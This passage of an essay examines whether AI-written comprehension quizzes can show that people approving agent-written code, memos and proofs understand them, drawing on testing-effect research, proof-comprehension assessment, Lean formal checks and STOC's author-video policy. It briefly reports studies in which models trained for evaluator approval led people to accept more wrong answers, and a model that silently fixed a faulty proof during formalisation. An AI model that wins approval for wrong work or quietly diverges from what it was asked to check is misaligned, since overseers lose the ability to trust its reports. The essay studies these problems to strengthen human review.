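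In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a similar mistake, the "illusion of explanatory depth". People said they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, but lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices work, because the attempt exposed gaps in their understanding. Someone who has struggled to get a program working has already found many of the gaps in their understanding of it, while someone who has read a fluent summary may have found none. This would account for the difference between the experiments, but nobody has tested the explanation on approvers.

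Asking people to predict what code will do can expose gaps in their understanding. In Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, 32 beginners read a description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs. They then read AI-written code for the function, which was sometimes faulty, and predicted what the code would return. They succeeded on only 32.5% of the tasks, and some trusted the code too much.

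An approval quiz could use the paired questions. For example, the approver could explain what should happen if the card processor's reply never arrives, and then what the code does in that case. If the two answers differ, the approver has found a fault without being told which line contains it. But the question mentions the lost reply, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the approver would have thought of that case unprompted.

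Like Examen's confidence ratings, self-ratings are useful only while nothing depends on them. If a rating of 4 unlocked the merge button, most approvers would soon choose 4. Asking about behaviour might be more informative than asking about understanding. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, respondents who said they read AI-generated code carefully also reported less often accepting code that later turned out to be faulty (a correlation of −0.53). But respondents supplied both answers themselves, and those who like to see themselves as careful may also forget their mistakes.

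### The missing experiment

The nearest precedent is *The role of comprehension in software inspection* (Dunsmore et al., 2000), which reports two experiments on whether people who understand code better also find more defects in it. Dunsmore and colleagues found a relationship but could not determine its precise nature. A modern version of these experiments could directly test whether scores on approval quizzes track the ability to find faults.

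The participants should be professional engineers, reviewing agent-written changes to a codebase they know. Only some changes would contain a planted fault, and the engineers would not know how many did. The fault should be there when the engineer first sees the code, so that they can't find it by remembering the code without it. Some faults should be visible in the diff, such as `<` in place of `<=`. Finding others, like the double charge, should require knowing a rule from elsewhere. Researchers should also vary where the faults appear. In *First Come First Served* (2022), reviewers were more likely to find the first of two defects in a change, although they did not think that position mattered.

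Each engineer would be randomly assigned to one of three conditions and stay in it throughout:

1. **Quiz.** The engineer reads the change, records a provisional verdict with any faults found, takes an AI-written quiz, and then gives a final verdict.
2. **Extra reading.** The engineer records a provisional verdict, then spends as long rereading the change as the quiz would have taken, and gives a final verdict.
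3. **No quiz.** The engineer reads the change and gives one verdict.

Comparing quiz scores with the provisional verdicts in the quiz condition shows whether the scores track the ability to find faults, because engineers record those verdicts before any question can give them a hint. The final verdicts show whether the gate leads people to approve fewer faulty changes. The extra-reading condition shows whether any improvement comes from the questions or from a few more minutes with the code. The question generator must not have access to the locations of the planted faults, or it may produce questions about them.

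Suppose the engineers in the quiz condition complete 200 reviews of faulty changes, with these invented results:

| | Found the fault before the quiz | Missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the quiz | 96 | 48 |
| Failed the quiz | 24 | 32 |

If the criterion is whether the engineer found the fault, the false-fail rate is 24 out of 120, or 20%, and the false-pass rate is 48 out of 80, or 60%. The engineer had found the fault in 67% of the 144 reviews that ended in a pass, compared with 60% of all 200 reviews. Such a quiz would be better than no quiz, but a pass would add very little to what the team already knew.

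Wrongly passing an engineer and wrongly failing one would do different amounts of harm. A wrong fail does harm mainly when the change is sound, because it delays work that should go ahead. If the change is faulty, an engineer who has found the fault will reject it anyway. Researchers would need quiz results for sound changes too, and could use each engineer's record of finding faults in other changes to judge who should have passed. Missing one fault may be bad luck, so each engineer should review several faulty changes.

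The experiment should also separate how well an engineer read a particular change from general programming skill. Researchers could check whether an engineer's quiz score on one change predicts the faults they find in that change better than the faults they find in other changes. If it doesn't, the quiz mainly tests programming ability, and the company could give it once a year instead of at every merge. Asking engineers to quickly rate their own understanding before the quiz would show whether the quiz reveals anything the rating doesn't.

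The full experiment would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% of faults found, each condition needs about 350 independent reviews of faulty changes. Reviews by the same engineer aren't independent, so more would be needed in practice. If each engineer reviewed six faulty changes, and the results of any two of their reviews had a correlation of 0.2, the experiment would need about 350 engineers in total across the three conditions.

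A study that tested only whether quiz scores track the ability to find faults would be much cheaper. With about 85 engineers, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between quiz scores and the number of faults found. A large software company could run this study itself, using old code changes whose faults were discovered only after the merge.

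## What taking the quiz does to understanding

Taking a quiz can improve an approver's understanding. Suppose the engineer reviewing the payments change gets the question about the lost reply wrong, reads the explanation, looks again at line 4 and notices the new transaction number. The engineer now understands the change better, and customers don't pay twice. But if the engineer then passes on a second attempt, the pass mostly shows that they read the explanation.

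This quiz improved someone's understanding by making them read and think, but it failed to measure that understanding. The question "Could this code charge a customer twice?" is an extreme case. It measures very little because it reveals where to look, yet it may do more good than any other question in the quiz. A question that a careful reader answers at once may measure understanding well but teach that reader nothing.

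Psychologists have studied how taking a test affects learning for more than a century. Nearly all of this research is on students, and most of it measures how well they remember what they studied, but remembering is only part of an approver's job.

### Five minutes later and a week later

The testing effect is the finding that retrieving material in a test improves later memory of it more than rereading does. The best-known demonstration is Roediger and Karpicke's *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006). In its first experiment, 120 undergraduates learned two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. Each student read one passage for seven minutes and then reread it for seven more. They read the other passage once and then spent seven minutes writing down everything they could remember, without feedback. They later took a final recall test on both passages, after a delay that varied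 between students.

| Time of the final test | Recalled after reading twice | Recalled after reading once and taking a test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes later | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days later | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week later | 42% | 56% |

Students who reread the passage remembered more at first, probably because they saw the whole passage again, while the test let students practise only the 70% or so that they could remember. Two days later, the tested students remembered more. Both differences were larger in a second experiment, with 180 students. Some students read a passage about 14 times over four five-minute periods. Others read it about three times in one period and then took three recall tests. After five minutes, the rereaders recalled 83% and the tested students 71%, but after a week the rereaders recalled 40% and the tested students 61%.

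The crossover matters because approvers decide within minutes of taking the quiz. If people remember code the way they remember these passages, an approver who spends six minutes rereading the diff will know slightly more about it when approving than one who spends six minutes answering questions. The quiz helps later, when the engineer is on call or has to modify the code. The testing effect is therefore a reason to use quizzes to reduce comprehension debt, but it gives little reason to expect a better decision about the current change.

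Rereading does not always have an early advantage over testing. Rowland (2014) pooled experiments that compared testing with restudying and found that testing was better on average even when the final test came less than a day later, though its advantage was larger after a day or more. Most of the experiments used word lists or word pairs, which are less like a diff than a prose passage is.

An approver also usually has the code on the screen, so they may look up an answer instead of remembering it. This may not matter much. In 2008, the psychologist Pooja Agarwal and her colleagues compared open-book and closed-book tests. When students got feedback, both kinds of test led to better long-term memory than restudying, and students did about equally well on the delayed test after either kind.

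Roediger and Karpicke also asked the students in the second experiment to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they expected to remember the passage in a week. Those who had only reread it gave the highest ratings but went on to remember the least. Their ratings averaged 4.8, compared with 4.0 for those who had taken three tests. An engineer who has scrolled through a diff three times may similarly feel ready to approve it, and a few questions would at least interrupt that feeling.

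### What the pooled results show

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, express the testing effect as a standardised difference:

g = (average score after testing − average score after restudying) / standard deviation

Across 159 comparisons from 61 studies, Rowland found that testing had an average advantage over restudying of g = 0.50. With an effect that size, the average person who took a test would outscore about 69% of those who restudied. Published studies showed a larger effect than unpublished ones (0.58 against 0.25), which might suggest that disappointing results are less likely to be published, though the gap almost disappeared among studies where people got feedback or did well on the first test.

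Classroom studies also show an effect, though not always as large. *Testing (Quizzing) Boosts Classroom Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) combined 222 studies with 48,478 students and found an average effect of 0.50, but some of the comparison groups did nothing in place of the quiz. *Testing frequency and student achievement* (Dietrichson, Seerup and colleagues, 2026) included only primary and secondary schools. Practice tests had an effect of 0.22 in studies that compared different pupils and 0.46 in studies that compared the same pupils with and without tests. For mathematics, *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* (Murray, Horner and Göbel) found only seven studies that compared testing with restudying. Their average effect was 0.18, and the confidence interval included zero.

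Whether feedback helps depends on how well people do on the first test. A 2017 meta-analysis by Adesope and colleagues found almost the same effect with feedback (0.63) as without it (0.60). Rowland's breakdown is more informative:

| First test | Advantage over restudying (g) |
|---|---|
| With feedback | 0.73 |
| No feedback, more than 75% correct | 0.56 |
| No feedback, 51–75% correct | 0.29 |
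| No feedback, 50% correct or less | 0.03 |

When a quiz gives no feedback, people learn only from what they can recall. If a quiz gates approval and reports only "fail", the approvers with the weakest understanding would therefore learn the least from it, unless failing sends them back to the code.

The evidence conflicts on which question format improves memory more. In Rowland's data, recognition tests, which included all the multiple-choice tests, had an effect size of 0.29, compared with 0.61 for tests that gave a cue and asked people to produce the answer. Adesope and colleagues found the opposite, with 0.70 for multiple-choice tests and 0.48 for short-answer tests. They also included experiments in which the comparison group did nothing or did something unrelated. Such experiments tend to produce larger effects, which may explain some of the disagreement. Multiple-choice questions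 can have lasting benefits. In Butler and Roediger's *Testing improves long-term retention in a simulated classroom setting*, taking a multiple-choice test soon after a lecture improved people's recall a month later, but so did studying a summary.

An approver needs to apply what they learned to questions the quiz didn't ask. Adesope and colleagues found an effect of 0.53 on tests of this kind of transfer, though from only 11 comparisons. According to Murray and colleagues, a 2018 meta-analysis by Pan and Rickard found that the benefit can carry over to new question formats and new kinds of problem, but perhaps not to material that the practice questions left out. Other experiments have found that it can spread to untested material, mainly when the material is closely connected. When the connections are weak, testing one part can make related parts harder to remember. Three questions about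 the retry loop might therefore strengthen an engineer's memory of the whole loop, but they probably won't help with the database change in the same pull request.

### Does the effect survive complex material?

Tamara van Gog and John Sweller argued in 2015 that the testing effect shrinks, and may disappear, as the parts of the material depend more on one another, which they call "element interactivity". Someone can learn the Spanish word for "cat" without knowing the word for "dog". But to work out how long the payment function pauses in total, an engineer has to combine the `<=` on line 3, the counter on line 8 and the calculation on line 9.

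One explanation is that testing helps people link separate items, and a connected text already supplies those links. Another is that people can hold only a few things in mind at once, and answering questions takes up capacity that people studying a worked solution can use to see how its parts fit together.

In some experiments, students learned to solve problems such as reading bus timetables or finding faults in electrical circuits. Those who alternated between worked examples and practice problems did no better than those who only studied examples. In another pair of experiments, students read a text of about 1,000 words on black holes and then either reread it or filled in missing words. Filling in words had no clear advantage over rereading when the text was in its normal order (an effect of 0.13), but it had a clear advantage when the researchers scrambled the sentences (0.58).

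Karpicke and Aue (2015), in *The Testing Effect Is Alive and Well with Complex Materials*, rejected almost all of Van Gog and Sweller's argument. Van Gog and Sweller had no way of measuring element interactivity, and their ratings look odd. They rated filling in single words as highly interactive, but drawing a diagram of how all the ideas in a text relate as low or medium. Karpicke and Aue used software to score how closely the sentences in each text were connected. The black-hole text was at the 88th percentile, but texts about brakes and pumps, which testing had helped people learn, scored higher. Jason Chan had also compared intact and scrambled texts, using questions that required people to relate several ideas, and found that testing clearly helped with both a day later.

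Karpicke and Aue blamed the weak results on the tests. Filling in a missing word doesn't require thinking about how the ideas fit together. An earlier experiment had found a reliable benefit from writing out the material in paragraphs but none from filling in blanks in the same material. In the problem-solving experiments, each practice problem came straight after a worked example, so students hardly had to remember anything.

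Rawson (2015), in *The Status of the Testing Effect for Complex Materials*, took a position in between, concluding that the effect for complex material usually points in the same direction but can be disappointingly small. The pooled effect in van Gog's problem-solving experiments was 0.19, and even combined, the experiments had less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect that small.

Two of the experiments that Rawson discusses are closer to code review, because they taught people to find faults. In one, undergraduates learned to troubleshoot electrical circuits. A week later, those who had only studied worked examples did better than those who had also solved practice problems, by 0.66 standard deviations. In the other, engineering students learned to diagnose malfunctions in a simulated distillation plant. Several days later, those who had diagnosed four malfunctions themselves did better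 on new ones than those who had studied four worked examples, by 0.98 standard deviations. The two experiments favored opposite methods, and neither settles what would happen with software.

Later research fits Rawson's view fairly well. Dietrichson and colleagues found that practice tests seemed less effective for complex material, although this analysis was exploratory. The mathematics result of 0.18 is similarly small. However, *After initial acquisition, problem-solving leads to better long-term problem-solving performance* (2025) reports an experiment in several primary-school classrooms with a fairly complex task. Five minutes after practice, pupils who had solved problems did not differ significantly from pupils who had studied worked examples. A week later, the problem-solving group did better.

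Van Gog and Sweller were probably wrong that the effect vanishes with complex material, but they may well have been right that it shrinks. Code is complex in their sense, since almost every line of the payment function depends on another, and so is a mathematical proof. A team should expect a benefit closer to 0.2 standard deviations than to 0.5. At 0.2, the average quizzed engineer would later outscore about 58% of engineers who had reread the code instead. Complexity also depends on the reader. An engineer who has written a dozen retry loops can understand this one at a glance, while a new graduate has to work through it line by line.

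The dispute also suggests which questions to ask if the aim is to teach. Answering "Which error makes the function try again?" is much like filling in a missing word. A question that asks the approver to trace what happens when the processor never replies makes them combine several lines of code, and it is also among the better questions for measuring understanding.

### Practice questions written by a model

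*Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (An, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) tested model-written questions in two undergraduate data science courses with about 60 students. For one week, the instructor paused every 10 to 15 minutes during lectures for five multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Google's Gemini. Students got immediate feedback and could retry as often as they liked. They averaged 89% on a quiz the following week. The instructor then taught another week's material without practice questions, and the average on the next quiz was 73%.

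The difference of 16 percentage points is large, but it is weak evidence that the practice questions raised scores. The two quizzes covered different material, so the second may simply have been harder. All the students had the questions in the same week, so there was no comparison group that week. The averages come from 31 and 27 anonymous scores, which An and colleagues couldn't match by student. In the second week, students were free to review the material but had no set activity in place of the questions, so even if the questions helped, some of the gain could have come from extra time on the material.

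The experiment also tested only questions that instructors had chosen. An and colleagues rejected about two-thirds of the questions the models wrote, and usually had to generate at least 15 to get five good ones. One rejected question asked for part of a table of numbers, and none of its four options was correct. Another asked for the name of the software described in a section called "What is Spark?" At that rejection rate, the instructors would have accepted every question in only about one in 27 unscreened three-question quizzes. The models were free versions from the first half of 2025, and today's would do much better.

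### Reading with a quiz in mind

Approvers may also read differently when they know a quiz is coming. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Test-Enhanced Learning*, frequent classroom tests lead students to study at a more regular pace. Roediger and Karpicke cite earlier reviews showing that students who expect regular tests study more and leave less of it until just before an exam. These habits develop over weeks of a course, and it is uncertain how far they apply to someone spending ten minutes on a diff. Oertel and colleagues kept their comprehension test secret because expecting it might have changed how people read.

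Extra reading is a nuisance in an experiment, but it may be the main benefit of a merge gate. If an engineer reads the whole retry loop because a quiz is coming, the benefit comes before the first question appears, and the questions can be quite ordinary. Not every change needs a quiz, either. Suppose a team quizzes a random one in five approvals and announces the choice only after the reviewer has approved. The reviewer still has a reason to read every change, but at the rates given earlier, the time spent on quizzes falls from nearly 40 minutes a day to about eight. The team gets no evidence about the other four approvals, so this arrangement makes sense as a way to encourage reading, but hardly at all as a gate.

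Expecting a quiz can also narrow what people read. Dietrichson and colleagues warn that tests can push schools to concentrate on what is tested and neglect the rest of the curriculum. If nearly every quiz asks about numerical limits, approvers will learn to look for the limits and will give less attention to a new transaction number on line 4 than they would have without the quiz. An approver could also ask a chatbot to predict the questions and study only those. The remedy is to vary the kinds of question and draw them from every part of the change, so that reading the whole diff is the easiest way to prepare.

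### Learning the wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions can also teach people things that aren't true. In 2005, Roediger and Elizabeth Marsh gave students a multiple-choice test and later asked for the same facts without options, warning them not to guess. The first test improved the students' answers overall, but it also led some to give the wrong options as answers. This happened more often when the first test had offered more wrong options. Andrew Butler and Roediger later found that telling people the correct answers reduced this harm.

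The distractors that best measure understanding are probably also the most likely to leave people with false beliefs. Nobody will believe that the payment function sends 900 requests, but an engineer who chooses "four requests and 14 seconds" has just worked out a reason to believe it, and without a correction may carry that belief into the next change to the retry code. Even an approver who passes may need correcting, because a pass mark of two out of three allows them to unlock the merge while holding a false belief about the third question.

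If the answer key were wrong, though, even approvers who had read the code correctly would learn its mistake from the feedback. Showing the file and line number, as Berdy's quiz does, makes such a mistake easier to spot.

### Feedback or retries

Feedback after each answer is good teaching, but it means the same question can't test understanding again. Once an engineer has read that the function sends four requests, asking again measures only whether they remember the answer. A quiz that gives full feedback therefore needs new questions for every retry, and even these will be easier if they cover the same lines of code.

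A team that mainly wants to measure understanding could withhold the answers until the engineer has passed or run out of attempts. It could then explain every question, including those the engineer got right, since some correct answers are guesses. After a failed attempt, the gate could identify the part of the code to reread without giving the answer. This sends the engineer back to the code and keeps the question more useful as a test, although it also shows where to look. A team that mainly wants engineers to learn can give full feedback immediately and let them continue, because it doesn't need the score.

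Timing creates a similar conflict. A quiz used as a gate has to come before the merge, but asking some of the questions later would be better for memory. Murray and colleagues found that spreading mathematics practice over several sessions worked better than doing it all at once, with an average effect of 0.28. Their evidence for this was much firmer than their evidence for testing itself. Karpicke and Aue's complaint about practice problems that come straight after a worked example applies equally to a quiz that comes straight after a diff.

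A company worried about comprehension debt could therefore send the engineer one or two questions about the payments change a week after the merge, with feedback and no pass mark. Answering would take a few minutes, and nobody would have a reason to cheat. The company could also send the questions to engineers who never reviewed the change but may have to repair it. It would first need to check the questions against the current code, since an agent may have rewritten the retry loop since the merge.

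## Quizzes on arguments and proofs

Approvers also sign off on arguments. Suppose the payments company asks its agent whether the software should retry failed payments more often, and the agent replies with a short memo:

1. Last month, 1,000 orders were still unpaid after three retries.
2. Staff wrote to those customers, and 600 of them paid the next day.
3. So about 60% of these failures come from temporary problems.
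4. One more retry would therefore recover about 600 sales a month.
5. An extra retry costs almost nothing, so the company should raise the limit to four.

Statement 4 doesn't follow from statement 3. The fourth retry would go out 16 seconds after the third failed, and a problem that clears up by the next day may well last longer than that. Statement 1 may also be false. The payment function marks an order as unpaid even if the processor took the money but its reply got lost, so some of the 600 customers may have paid twice.

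A reader can notice the gap before statement 4 by thinking about the memo. The false premise is harder to catch, because an approver can follow every step, see the gap, and still have no reason to doubt the figure of 1,000. To find that mistake, the approver has to look at the code or the processor's records.

The answer key is also harder to establish for an argument than for code, where somebody can often settle a disputed answer by running the code. The company could test the memo's argument by trying a fourth retry for a few weeks and counting the recovered sales, but the memo is supposed to help it decide whether to do that. The key therefore depends on somebody's reading of the argument, and if the agent wrote the quiz, the key may contain the same mistake as the memo.

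### Understanding and agreement

A quiz question can test whether approvers know what an argument is or whether they can tell if it is right, and careless wording confuses the two. Suppose the question is "How many sales would a fourth retry recover?" and the answer marked correct is 600. An approver who believed the memo gets it right, while one who saw the gap in its argument and answers "we can't tell" gets it wrong. Adding "according to the memo" fixes this, but then a correct answer shows only that the approver knows what the agent argued.

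People can explain arguments they reject, as lawyers do with the other side's case, and agree with arguments they couldn't explain. An approval should mean that the approver understood the argument and then accepted it, but a quiz can test only the understanding. Some disagreements have no answer key, such as whether a few more sales are worth a higher risk of charging somebody twice.

Agreement is poor evidence of understanding, partly because a fluent explanation can easily produce agreement. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions with advice from an AI system, including some from the American law-school admission test about the logic of short arguments. People were more likely to accept the advice when it came with an explanation, whether the advice was right or wrong.

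Research on language models has found similar results. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, though the answers were no more accurate. People overestimated less when the wording of the explanation reflected the model's uncertainty. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contained contradictions.

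Training can widen the gap, because developers commonly reward models for answers that human evaluators approve of. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that after such training, people working under a time limit accepted more of a model's wrong answers to reading questions and programming tasks, although the model had not become better at either. In a 2025 study of political conversations between AI models and nearly 77,000 people, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

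A persuasive argument can also help, provided somebody argues the other side. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about a story they could not read. They got 60% right unaided and 88% right after reading a debate between two models that defended opposite answers. A company could have a second model write the case against the memo before anyone approves it, which may improve the decision more than a quiz would.

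All these experiments used older models. Today's models are right more often, so people who agree with them are right more often too, but that doesn't help an approver recognise when the model is wrong.

### Seven kinds of question about a proof

Mathematics teachers usually check whether students understand someone else's proof by asking them to reproduce it from memory, according to Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos's slides for *La lectura de demostraciones matemáticas*. In *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*, Mejía-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues (2012) proposed seven kinds of question instead, building on Yang and Lin's earlier model of how school pupils read geometry proofs. Three kinds are local, about particular terms or lines, and four are holistic, about the proof as a whole.

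A short proof can illustrate all seven. The claim is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1.

1. x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x + 1)(x − 1)².
2. (x − 1)² is never negative, because it is a square.
3. x + 1 is not negative, because x ≥ −1.
4. Multiplying two numbers that aren't negative never gives a negative number, so the claim is true.

| Kind | Question | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Local: meaning of terms | Which of −2, −1 and 0 does the claim cover? | −1 and 0 |
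| Local: logical status | Does the proof assume that x ≥ −1 or establish it? | It assumes it |
| Local: justification | Which line fails without the assumption that x ≥ −1? | Line 3 |
| Holistic: summary | What is the main idea? | Split the expression into factors that can't be negative |
| Holistic: modular structure | What does line 1 do for the rest of the proof? | It replaces one hard question about a sign with two easy ones, which lines 2 and 3 answer |
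| Holistic: transfer | Could the same method show that x³ − 3x + 2 is never negative when x ≥ −2? | Yes, because it equals (x + 2)(x − 1)² |
| Holistic: example | What do the two factors in line 1 equal when x = 0? | Both equal 1, and so does the original expression |

A reader can follow each step of a proof without understanding the proof as a whole. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student on a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began presenting it, his advisor stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He didn't really understand the result until years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

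Readers can also understand a proof's overall plan without following its details, which is the greater risk for an approver who starts with a model's summary. Members of Mejía-Ramos's group compared ordinary proofs with "structured" ones, which are meant to make the plan easier to see. Students who read the structured version were better at picking out a good summary. They did somewhat worse on questions about justification, transfer and examples, though most of those differences were not statistically significant.

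A test may not need so many kinds of question. Davies (2020), in *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, asked people to summarise a proof in writing while they could still see it, then had judges pick the better summary from each pair. Davies argues from the results that proof comprehension among early undergraduates is a single quality. If so, one good summary might reveal about as much as seven questions. However, this method needs a set of summaries to compare, and a gate usually has only one approver per argument. Fortnow's experience also suggests that comprehension may involve two separate qualities when the proof is at the edge of research.

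### Questions that expose a mistake

The proof about x³ − x² − x + 1 is based on an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026). The paper's version is wrong. It factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and concludes that the expression can't be negative because neither factor can be.

An approver who skims that version could answer the summary question correctly, since the main idea is the same. The example question would reveal the mistake, because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the faulty product equals −1. Asking what the assumption x ≥ −1 is for would also reveal it. The square (x + 1)² is never negative, and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1, so the assumption contributes nothing to the faulty proof. Most assumptions in a correct proof are needed somewhere, so an approver who can't find the line that needs one should look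 again, even if the model that wrote the question detected no error.

Three questions about the retry memo show a similar range.

1. How many sales a month does the agent expect a fourth retry to recover?
2. If only 100 customers had paid the next day, which later statements would have to change?
3. Which step fails if most of these problems last longer than a minute?

Anyone who has read a one-sentence summary can answer "600" to the first question. The second question requires knowing how the statements depend on each other. The correct answer is that statement 3 would fall to 10% and statement 4 to 100 sales, which would also weaken the case for statement 5. The third question exposes the gap between statements 3 and 4, but it gives the approver the objection, as "Could this code charge a customer twice?" does.

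A less revealing version would ask what else must be true for each of statements 3, 4 and 5 to follow from the statements before it. This version doesn't single out the weak step, and the question generator can produce it without having detected the gap. However, it has no fixed answer key, so somebody has to judge the answers.

None of these questions tests the false premise. To test it, the quiz has to ask about evidence, for example "How does the company know that the 1,000 orders were unpaid?" An approver who looks for the answer will end up at line 10 of the payment function. A quiz on an argument should therefore include at least one question that the approver can't answer from the argument alone. The best response may be "I don't know, and I need to before I approve this," which a multiple-choice gate would normally count as a failure.

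### How long a validated test takes

Writing questions from the seven-part model is quick. In *Proof comprehension questions* (2021), a University of Edinburgh blog post, a lecturer describes using the model to write multiple-choice questions for a third-year analysis course. The average score was about 75%, which the lecturer took to mean that students found the questions quite hard.

Showing that such questions work takes much longer. Mejía-Ramos and his colleagues set out to develop tests for just three proofs, of the kind students meet in their first proof-based courses. According to the project's summary on Grantome, a website that lists research grants, they began by interviewing a small group of mathematics students with open-ended questions based on the model, and used the answers to create the later test. The finished tests were short, multiple-choice and reliable, and 201 students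 took the test for one of the theorems. The researchers published their method in 2017, five years after the model.

An instant quiz skips all of this. The interviews can show that students misread a question or give a right answer for a wrong reason. They also supply wrong options that real people believe. The 201 answers give a fair idea of how hard each question is, while a gate with one or two approvers has too few answers to estimate this.

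Even these tests measure comprehension, not the ability to spot a faulty proof. Fagan (2019), in *Assessing ITP Students' Validating Ability*, developed a multiple-choice test of the ability to spot faults, which is closer to an approver's job. Fagan surveyed 228 mathematicians and held two focus groups to find out what commonly makes a student's proof invalid. Fagan then took the wrong answer choices from responses to an open-ended version and piloted the multiple-choice test with 187 students. A company could copy the first step fairly easily by asking its experienced staff what usually goes wrong in the arguments they approve, such as a figure that doesn't measure what its label suggests.

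### What a formal check leaves to the reader

A computer can settle whether the reasoning in a mathematical proof is correct. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually with software, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs and a program that checks them. If Lean accepts a proof, the approver can know that the theorem is true without following the steps, but still needs to know what the theorem states.

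Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, gives an example of how a formal statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean as a statement about all natural numbers a, b and c. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that version is false.

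Lean would accept that as a properly written statement but reject any proof of it, which would reveal the mistake. A condition that was too strict could go unnoticed. If the statement accidentally required a to be a whole number greater than 0 and less than 1, the theorem would be true simply because no number met the condition, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

A Lean file may also contain a different theorem from the one in the paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 290 of them with Lean code. For around 38 of those, according to Xena, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, also considers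 this kind of mismatch a more serious issue than bugs in Lean.

Even reading the statement can be a lot of work. The startup Axiom's system produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Understanding the statement means reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and as of November the Xena post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the system proved the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

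An approval quiz suits this problem quite well because it can include questions about small cases, such as "Does this statement cover a = 0?" Lean can often determine the correct answer, as running the code can for a quiz about software. The approver still has to judge whether the statement should cover that case.

A formal check also doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the faulty proof with the wrong factors and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model quietly found the right factors and returned a correct proof, which Lean accepted. An approver who took Lean's acceptance as a check of the written proof would have approved a bad argument for a true claim.

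Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. One estimate in the written paper needs bounds on four more derivatives of a function than it controls, while the closest results in the Lean code need five. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the written proof is wrong. The Lean proof is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether blow-up happens, but a reader who wants to use that estimate in new work has to check the written argument.

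A formal check would not have been enough to correct the retry memo. If someone wrote statements 1 to 5 in a formal language, the software would reject the step from 3 to 4 until the missing assumption was added. But it would accept "1,000 orders were unpaid" as a starting point, because it cannot check what happened at the card processor.

### Asking authors to explain themselves

AI now lets people produce proofs of important results without understanding them, and theoretical computer scientists have begun to test authors directly. The ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, requires every submission to its 2027 meeting to include a video in which an author explains the work, mainly to make sure that the authors understand the result. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes a worry that speakers will be unable to answer basic questions about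 their own papers. Its *Call for Papers* presents the video requirement and the other new rules as experiments.

Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show at least one author on screen. Authors may use AI to prepare slides or edit the recording, but not to generate the presentation. They should cover the problem, the main results, the intuition behind the proofs, and the main difficulties and how the paper overcomes them. In Mejía-Ramos's terms, nearly all of these are holistic questions, so an author who understands the overall plan of the proofs but never checked the details could do well.

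The video covers far more of a paper than three multiple-choice questions could, and it needs no answer key, which could be wrong. But the author can avoid the parts they don't understand, and nobody can ask a follow-up question. Only one author has to appear, so the video provides no evidence about the others. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), Fortnow expects reviewers could easily tell if an author was reading an AI-written script. He worries more that judging papers by their videos will hurt authors who aren't native English speakers, or make unconscious bias worse.

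A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, but reviewers don't have to watch the videos. They may also reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering its technical merits. That gives one person's impression of a talk a lot of weight, and a speaker who understands the proof could have their paper rejected for being nervous.

The public list for STOC contains 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. At 25 minutes each, the videos would take nearly 700 hours to watch, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members if only one of them watched each video. The committee will announce its decisions on February 1, 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the videos helped it identify authors who don't understand their papers.

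University departments have a similar problem when they hire. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) quotes a group of theory faculty who recommend that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. The group also recommends testing how thoroughly the candidate understands those works, for example through a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the mathematics at a blackboard, or through interviews with more mathematical substance.

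The limit of three papers makes the test practical, because a committee can question someone closely about three but not about thirty. A chalk talk, unlike a video, also allows follow-up questions, such as where the proof needs a particular assumption and what would go wrong without it. Candidates can prepare, but preparing well enough to answer unexpected questions about a proof is hard to distinguish from understanding it.

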